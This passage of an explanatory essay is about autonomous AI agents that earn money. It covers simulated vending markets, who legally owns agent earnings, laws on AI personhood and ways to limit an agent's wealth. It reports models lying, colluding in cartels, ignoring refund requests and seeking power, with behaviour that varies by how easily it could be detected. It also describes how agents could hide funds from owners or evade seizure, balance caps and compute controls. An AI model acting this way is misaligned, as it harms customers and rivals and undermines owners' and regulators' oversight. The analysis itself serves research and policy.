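Awareness of the simulation can also make a model behave better. Opus 4.8 turned down one offer to collude because it was risky and probably broke the rules. Andon Labs thinks this model usually declined to act unethically to avoid the consequences. Fable 5 was willing to lie and collude, but refused to commit insurance fraud even when Andon Labs tried to get it to. Andon Labs speculates that Fable 5's limits depend on how easily someone could detect the behaviour, but warns against reading too much into one evaluation. If that is right,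 good behaviour in a closely watched test would be weak evidence of how a model will behave in a market that nobody polices.

Anthropic's own tests of Opus 5 were more favourable. Based on an automated audit of the model's behaviour, Anthropic called it the company's most aligned to date, meaning that it did best at acting as its developers intended. The two findings can both be true, because the audit covers many kinds of situation, while the Arena combines rivals, a demand for profit and a management that never acts. A developer who chooses between models using such an audit could therefore miss conduct that appears only in competition. Andon Labs sells evaluations to AI developers, so it has some interest in finding problems that their audits don't detect.

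These doubts are mostly about how agents would behave outside a test, not whether cheating makes money. If a supplier cuts its price because of an invented quote, the agent saves money whether or not it knows the supplier is simulated.

### Courts, reputations and repeat customers

Real markets punish misconduct in ways the simulation does not. Opus 5 reasoned that it could ignore emails about refunds because it saw no clear penalty for doing so, and the July round did not penalize it.

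With real customers, the same policy might lose money. Suppose an office worker's snack purchases earn the agent a profit of 75 cents a week. If refusing a $3.50 refund drives away this customer, who would otherwise have kept buying for a year, the agent saves $3.50 but loses $39 in profit. It also loses the profit from any colleagues who hear about the refusal and stop buying.

The threat of a fine can outweigh the gain from a cartel. Price-fixing that brings in an extra $500 a year loses money on average if the yearly chance of a $50,000 fine exceeds 1 per cent. Opus 5 recognised that one proposed price floor could break the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, and refused it. But it still proposed that the agents divide the products between them, which can break the same law.

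The simulation therefore probably exaggerates what misconduct would earn in an ordinary shop. It may be more accurate for agents that trade through cryptocurrency wallets. A buyer who pays 2 cents for a dictionary entry is unlikely to sue over it, and a seller with a bad reputation can receive money at a new address the next day. An agent with $1,000 and no operator behind it can't lose more than $1,000, so a $50,000 fine would deter it less than it would a company. Repeat business could still keep such an agent honest, but only if customers could recognise it.

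### Taking more than the task needs

Opus 5 went into wholesale without being told to. It offered its competitors bulk discounts if they followed its lead on retail prices, according to TechFeed. Fable 5 planned something similar and described the aim as "locking him into a dependent relationship where I control the supply chain". Andon Labs calls such conduct power-seeking. The task was to increase a bank balance, and this was also a sensible way to do it, so the conduct doesn't show that either model would keep collecting money or influence once it had enough.

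*Emergent Price-Fixing by LLM Auction Agents* describes simulated eight-round auctions in which language models could message each other. All the models tested used the messages to form cartels, although no prompt had suggested it. This makes it harder to blame the cartels in the Arena entirely on the words "whatever it takes". But bidders that collude are still doing their assigned task, because they are trying to do well in the auction.

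Alibaba researchers reported that an agent mined cryptocurrency during training. This was closer to acquisitiveness than anything in these simulations, because mining was not part of the agent's task.

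## Who legally owns what an agent earns

In US law, an AI system can manage assets but cannot own them, as Mondaq's *Are Contracts Made By AI Agents Legally Enforceable?* explains, and courts must attribute its actions to a person or a company. The agent in Alibaba's training run therefore did not own any cryptocurrency it may have mined. Likewise, the menu agent's $1,200 profit belongs to Ines. She also owes its unpaid bills and the tax on its earnings, even if she hasn't looked at the wallet for months.

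Courts approach harm in the same way. Qu and colleagues cite a 2025 Florida case in which a federal judge let a product liability claim over a teenager's suicide proceed against a chatbot's developers.

Daniel Gervais, a law professor, and John Nay, a fellow at Stanford's centre for legal informatics, think an operator should not be excused just because nobody told the agent to do what it did. According to Mondaq's *When Your AI Agent Acts On Its Own*, they argue that courts already infer intent from conduct and attribute it to companies, which have no minds. They want courts to consider, among other things, how far the agent departed from its instructions, how persistently it pursued its goal and whether anyone can reconstruct what it did. These factors would let a court hold Ines responsible without deciding whether the agent is a person, but they are not yet a recognised legal test.

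### What an owner can take

Ownership matters for market selection because an owner can take the profit. An agent may be set to keep everything it earns, but its actual retention rate also depends on how often somebody empties the wallet. For example, suppose an agent starts with $1,000, earns 5 per cent a month and keeps all of it. If there is a chance of just under 5 per cent each month that its owner takes the whole balance, its average growth falls to zero. About one in six such agents would go three years without a withdrawal and reach $5,792.

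Even if Ines, the owner, doesn't want the money, a supplier who won a lawsuit against her could claim it, and so could the tax office.

Legal ownership gives an operator less control when the agent has sole custody. If the only key is inside protected hardware and the program there doesn't accept instructions from Ines, she owns the money but cannot move it, and a court order against her won't get a transaction signed. She would still owe tax, which at a rate of 25 per cent would mean paying $300 from other funds on a profit of $1,200. Andy Ayrey's lawyers worried about a similar bill for Truth Terminal's tokens. An operator who takes tax advice would probably keep a key so that the agent's earnings can cover the tax.

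### Laws against AI personhood

Some US states have written the present rule into statute, at first for reasons that had little to do with money. In 2022, Idaho passed a law denying personhood to AI, animals, the environment and inanimate objects. *Legislating Nonpersonhood* (Liebman, 2026) describes how the bill's sponsor warned of orangutans with legal rights, trees that own themselves and brothels staffed by robots.

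A Utah law bars courts and other public bodies from granting AI legal personhood or recognising it (Utah Legislature, 2024). The law defines legal personhood as the rights and obligations of an individual or any other legal person, so the ban covers the legal status of a company as well as that of a human. In April 2026, Tennessee excluded AI, software and machines of any type from the definition of "person" in its legal code, according to the bill tracker FastDemocracy.

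Liebman found that North Dakota legislators removed a ban on AI personhood from a bill before passing it in 2023, leaving only a general definition of "person". AI Frontiers' *It’s Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026) still counts North Dakota among the states that ban it.

Newer bills deal with property directly. BillTrack50 reports that a Missouri House committee voted 10 to 0 in February 2026 for a bill under which AI systems could not own property or be legally responsible for their actions. Another bill on BillTrack50 would attribute all assets associated with an AI system to the people or organisations responsible for it. That would settle who owns the menu agent's balance, if Ines could be found.

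For now, these laws change little, because AI systems already had no such rights. AI Frontiers says they mainly prevent judges from recognising AI personhood in future. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) objects that none of them has an expiry date or distinguishes present systems from later ones. It proposes requiring legislators to renew such laws after, say, ten years.

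The Nonhuman Rights Project challenged Utah's law in court as vague and unconstitutional in its *Complaint for Declaratory Relief* (2025). The Regulatory Review described the case as pending in June 2026. The case concerns whether legislators may restrict the courts in this way, so it doesn't address whether an AI agent could run a company.

### Companies with no people in them

A company is already a legal person that can own property. In 2014, the legal scholar Shawn Bayern proposed a three-step method for using a company to give software most of the benefits of ownership.

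1. A person sets up a limited liability company, a US form of business whose owners are called members, and becomes its only member.
2. The operating agreement, the contract that governs the company, commits it to do whatever a particular piece of software decides.
3. The member withdraws and leaves the company with no members.

If Ines did this with the menu agent, the $1,200 would belong to the company. The agent would decide how to spend it, and nobody would be entitled to take it out as profit. The retention rate could be 100 per cent, and the law would protect it.

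The main legal objection is that a company with no members may not last. Under the model statute that many states have followed, a company dissolves after 90 consecutive days without a member. Bayern treats this as a default rule that the operating agreement can override. A judge might reply that an operating agreement is a contract among members, and that legislators never meant it to govern a company that has none. Two companies could try to avoid the problem by each becoming the other's only member, but a judge might disregard that arrangement too.

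Lynn LoPucki, another legal scholar, agreed that the method could work but thought it dangerous. In *Algorithmic Entities* (2018), he argued that software could lawfully control most kinds of company in most countries. Governments often don't know who controls the companies they register, and a company can move its registration if one state tightens its rules. LoPucki expected software-controlled companies to do best in crime, where they would benefit most from having no human controller to punish.

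The state laws against AI personhood don't clearly rule out this approach. AI Frontiers points out that they don't address whether a non-person can run a corporation, and in September 2026 it still described such a company as something somebody might try. Liebman cites an article by Linda Halsey, who argues that Idaho should repeal its ban because the ban conflicts with the legal personhood of companies that operate through AI. Bills in Missouri, Ohio and Wisconsin would bar AI systems from corporate office, but Bayern's method binds the company to follow the software's decisions without giving the software an office.

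Argentina's government openly tried to create companies that AI agents would own and operate. President Javier Milei announced this "non-human corporation" in June 2026, with human shareholders optional, according to Daily Maverick's *Crossed Wires* (2026). Under the draft quoted in MDZ's *Ley de Sociedades*, an automated company would answer for damage with its own assets, and the draft named nobody else who would have to pay.

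The government gave way in August, when Patricia Bullrich, who leads its senators, announced that a natural or legal person would have to take responsibility for each automated company, according to La Nación's *Cambios en el Senado*. El Cronista's *El proyecto de Sturzenegger que Bullrich busca destrabar* says the planned rule would instead require identifiable humans, and reports that senators were still negotiating. The difference matters because if any legal person qualifies, one automated company might be able to take responsibility for another.

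In a trust, a person or company acting as trustee would own the money and have a duty to spend it on the agent's behalf. The "legal container" planned for Truth Terminal might work roughly this way. Trust law normally requires a beneficiary who can take the trustee to court, and software can't. Many US states make exceptions for pets and certain other purposes, and let a named person enforce the trust instead. A trust could protect the agent's savings from Ines and her creditors, so the retention rate could be high. But the agent could not buy a copy of itself unless the trustee agreed to pay.

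### Dividing the profit with a developer

The developer of an agent that copies itself can also determine who gets the money by how they design its wallets. Qu and colleagues' three arrangements would give quite different results for the menu agent. The table assumes a profit of $1,200 a month and a price of $6,000 for a copy.

| Arrangement | What the developer gets | When one agent can afford a copy |
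|---|---|---|
| Independent wallets | Nothing | After five months |
| One shared wallet | Whatever it withdraws | After five months if the developer withdraws nothing, never if it withdraws everything |
| Private wallet, with half the profit above a balance of $3,000 going to the developer | $3,300 by the end of the eighth month | After eight months |

A shared wallet gives the developer a veto, but it also weakens selection among the copies, because those that lose money can keep running on what the others earn. If the developer allowed it, two profitable agents could also pay for a third in two and a half months.

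The third arrangement depends on what exactly the developer takes. The table assumes half of each month's new profit. If the agent instead had to hand over half of everything above $3,000 each month, it could never afford a copy. After each payment, its balance would approach

threshold + monthly profit × (1 − *f*) ÷ *f*

where *f* is the share of the surplus that it hands over. Here that is $4,200, and even just before a payment the balance would stay below $5,400. A developer could choose the two numbers so that an agent can survive bad months but has to ask before it multiplies.

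Qu and colleagues expect the two arrangements that bring the developer income to come first. They add that a profit-seeking developer has reason to grant an agent some independence, because an agent less tied to one platform loses less when that platform suspends its account or changes the rules. This favours the private wallet with payments. But other people may release agents with independent wallets as open-ended experiments, which Qu and colleagues compare to the early days of Bitcoin.

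The prediction is reasonable but rests only on incentives, and Automaton is already a partial exception. Its developer can earn money by selling servers and model access to agents. A company that sells these services might prefer agents to keep their profit, because the agents would then have more to spend.

None of these arrangements makes the agent a legal owner. A developer who chooses independent wallets gives up custody, but a court could still order that developer to pay compensation.

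### The case for letting agents own property

Peter Salib, a legal scholar, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, argue that advanced AI systems should be able to own property and make contracts. They are concerned about AI systems whose goals conflict with people's. Such a system gains little by cooperating if people can take whatever it has and switch it off, and people have a reason to act first if they expect it to resist. Both sides might prefer peace, but neither can rely on the other. If the system had enforceable rights, both sides could gain from a long series of trades, and either would lose those gains by attacking.

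Suppose a future menu agent has saved $3,000, splits its monthly profit of $1,200 equally with Ines, and would stop working if she took its savings. If the business has a year left, her share of future profit is worth $7,200, so she gains more by leaving the savings alone. If it has only four months left, her share is worth $2,400, and she gains more by taking them. An agent that foresees this has a reason to hide money from the beginning. A property right that Ines could not override would remove that reason.

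But Ines could also take the $3,000 and replace the agent with one that forwards all its profit, which would bring her $1,200 a month instead of $600. The argument therefore applies to AI systems that people cannot easily replace or overpower. People can easily do that with today's agents. AI Frontiers supports keeping legal personhood open as an option for AI, but agrees that current language models probably should not have it.

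Property might also make an agent easier to punish. AI Frontiers argues that an agent with goals needs money or computing power to pursue them, so a fine could deter it even if it isn't conscious, much as fines deter companies. It also says nobody knows whether this would work. The evidence is mixed. When Opus 5 ran a simulated vending business, it rejected one cartel scheme as possibly illegal but proposed another.

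Milei made a similar case for his corporations. According to Daily Maverick, he argued that legal status would bring AI agents inside the legal system, where authorities could fine them, seize their assets or dissolve them. He was answering the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who had warned that legal personhood would give AI a master key to the financial and political system, with no human left to hold accountable. Harari added that prison, the ultimate deterrent for a human executive, would not deter a machine.

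Milei's answer works only for agents that register. An agent intended to break the law can keep using an anonymous wallet. Dissolving a company also doesn't delete the software that ran it.

Property rights would also protect an agent's savings from its owner. A law that stops a thief from emptying the wallet would also stop Ines, which would remove the risk of seizure that lowered the average growth of an agent's money. Two of the four links, custody and retention, would then have legal support. AI Frontiers accepts that agents could use such rights to build up wealth at everyone else's expense, but adds that a sufficiently powerful AI might do so without them.

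Qu and colleagues worry that the people behind an agent could use its full personhood to shield themselves from liability. Someone could put $1,000 into a company, hand it to an agent and withdraw the profits each month. If the agent then did $50,000 of damage, its victims could recover only the $1,000. For agents like those now in use, this objection seems stronger than the case for peaceful trade, because there are already people who would benefit from the shield but no AI systems that people would have to bargain with.

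### What could limit an agent's wealth

The main remedies act on different links between earning money and multiplying, and most work poorly when nobody knows who launched the agent.

| Remedy | Link it weakens | Does it reach an agent whose operator is unknown? |
|---|---|---|
| Limited legal status with insurance or a bond | Earning more than it costs to run | Only if hosts or customers refuse uninsured agents |
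| Funds that authorities can seize | Custody | Sometimes, if they can identify the address and someone can freeze the token |
| Continuing liability for whoever launched the agent | Keeping the profit | No, unless it extends to others who helped or benefited |
| A cap on the balance | Keeping enough to pay for copies | Hardly, since the agent can open more wallets |

Qu and colleagues describe a limited legal status that would let people sue or fine an agent and require it to carry insurance or post a bond, without giving it human-like rights. Requiring insurance would also drive out agents that earn too little to cover the harm they might do. A premium of $150 a month would turn the menu agent's $102 surplus in its leaner months into a loss. But an agent can pay fines from its own funds only if it legally owns them, so a badly drafted status could strengthen the agent's claim to money against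 its operator. Utah's ban would probably rule out such a status there, because the ban's definition of personhood includes obligations as well as rights.

Seizure doesn't require a new legal status, and it can work without a known operator because a stablecoin issuer can freeze an address regardless of who controls it. Marino and Juels describe several ways an agent could avoid this, such as choosing an issuer or exchange with lax checks, or sending its money through a mixer, a service that pools many users' coins to hide where they came from. They also note that criminals still launder money through stablecoins that the issuer can freeze. An agent that keeps its savings in bitcoin, which has no issuer, would risk seizure mainly when it tried to exchange the bitcoin.

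Continuing liability would remove the shield. Qu and colleagues would hold people responsible if they materially helped to launch an agent or benefited from it, especially if they left out required safeguards. In the example of $50,000 in damage, the person behind the company would owe the remaining $49,000. Someone facing that risk has good reason to keep a key, limit the agent's spending and avoid leaving it a large balance. Investigators can also trace payments to an owner who receives a share of the profit, whereas an agent with an independent wallet may send its developer nothing.

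If no trail connects an agent to an owner, there may be nobody to sue. Harvard Magazine's *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* describes a proposal that compares AI systems to animals in medieval English law. Owners were responsible for their dogs. People largely tolerated wild foxes but tried to eliminate wolves, which were dangerous and beyond anyone's control. A dangerous agent without an owner would be like a wolf, so the priority would be to stop it. Compensation for its victims would have to come from its wallet or another source.

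A cap on balances would most directly limit the savings that pay for copies. The menu agent needs at least $290 to survive a bad month and $6,000 to buy a copy, so a $3,000 cap would leave it a comfortable reserve but stop it from saving enough for a copy. But two agents could pool $3,000 each, or one agent could split the money among ten wallets. It could also pay for servers years in advance and keep almost no cash. Enforcing a cap would therefore require a register of each agent's wallets and some check on its prepaid computing, and only an agent with a known operator is likely to provide these. A developer can more easily impose a cap through the private wallet with payments, by writing the rule into the software.

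Controls on computing power would reach more of the agents that have no known operator. Qu and colleagues suggest watching for unusual patterns in automated server rentals, adding costs for fully automated customers and checking that a human is involved when the stakes are high. These measures would make it harder for an agent to use its money to run copies of itself, and a hosting company could apply them without knowing who launched the agent. They would also inconvenience ordinary businesses, which routinely automate their server rentals.

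Qu and colleagues expect some agents to get past such controls by spreading across hosts and countries. They conclude that central control can affect how common self-sovereign agents become but can't prevent them altogether. Even partial control could stop one line of agents from growing if hosts shut down copies fast enough.
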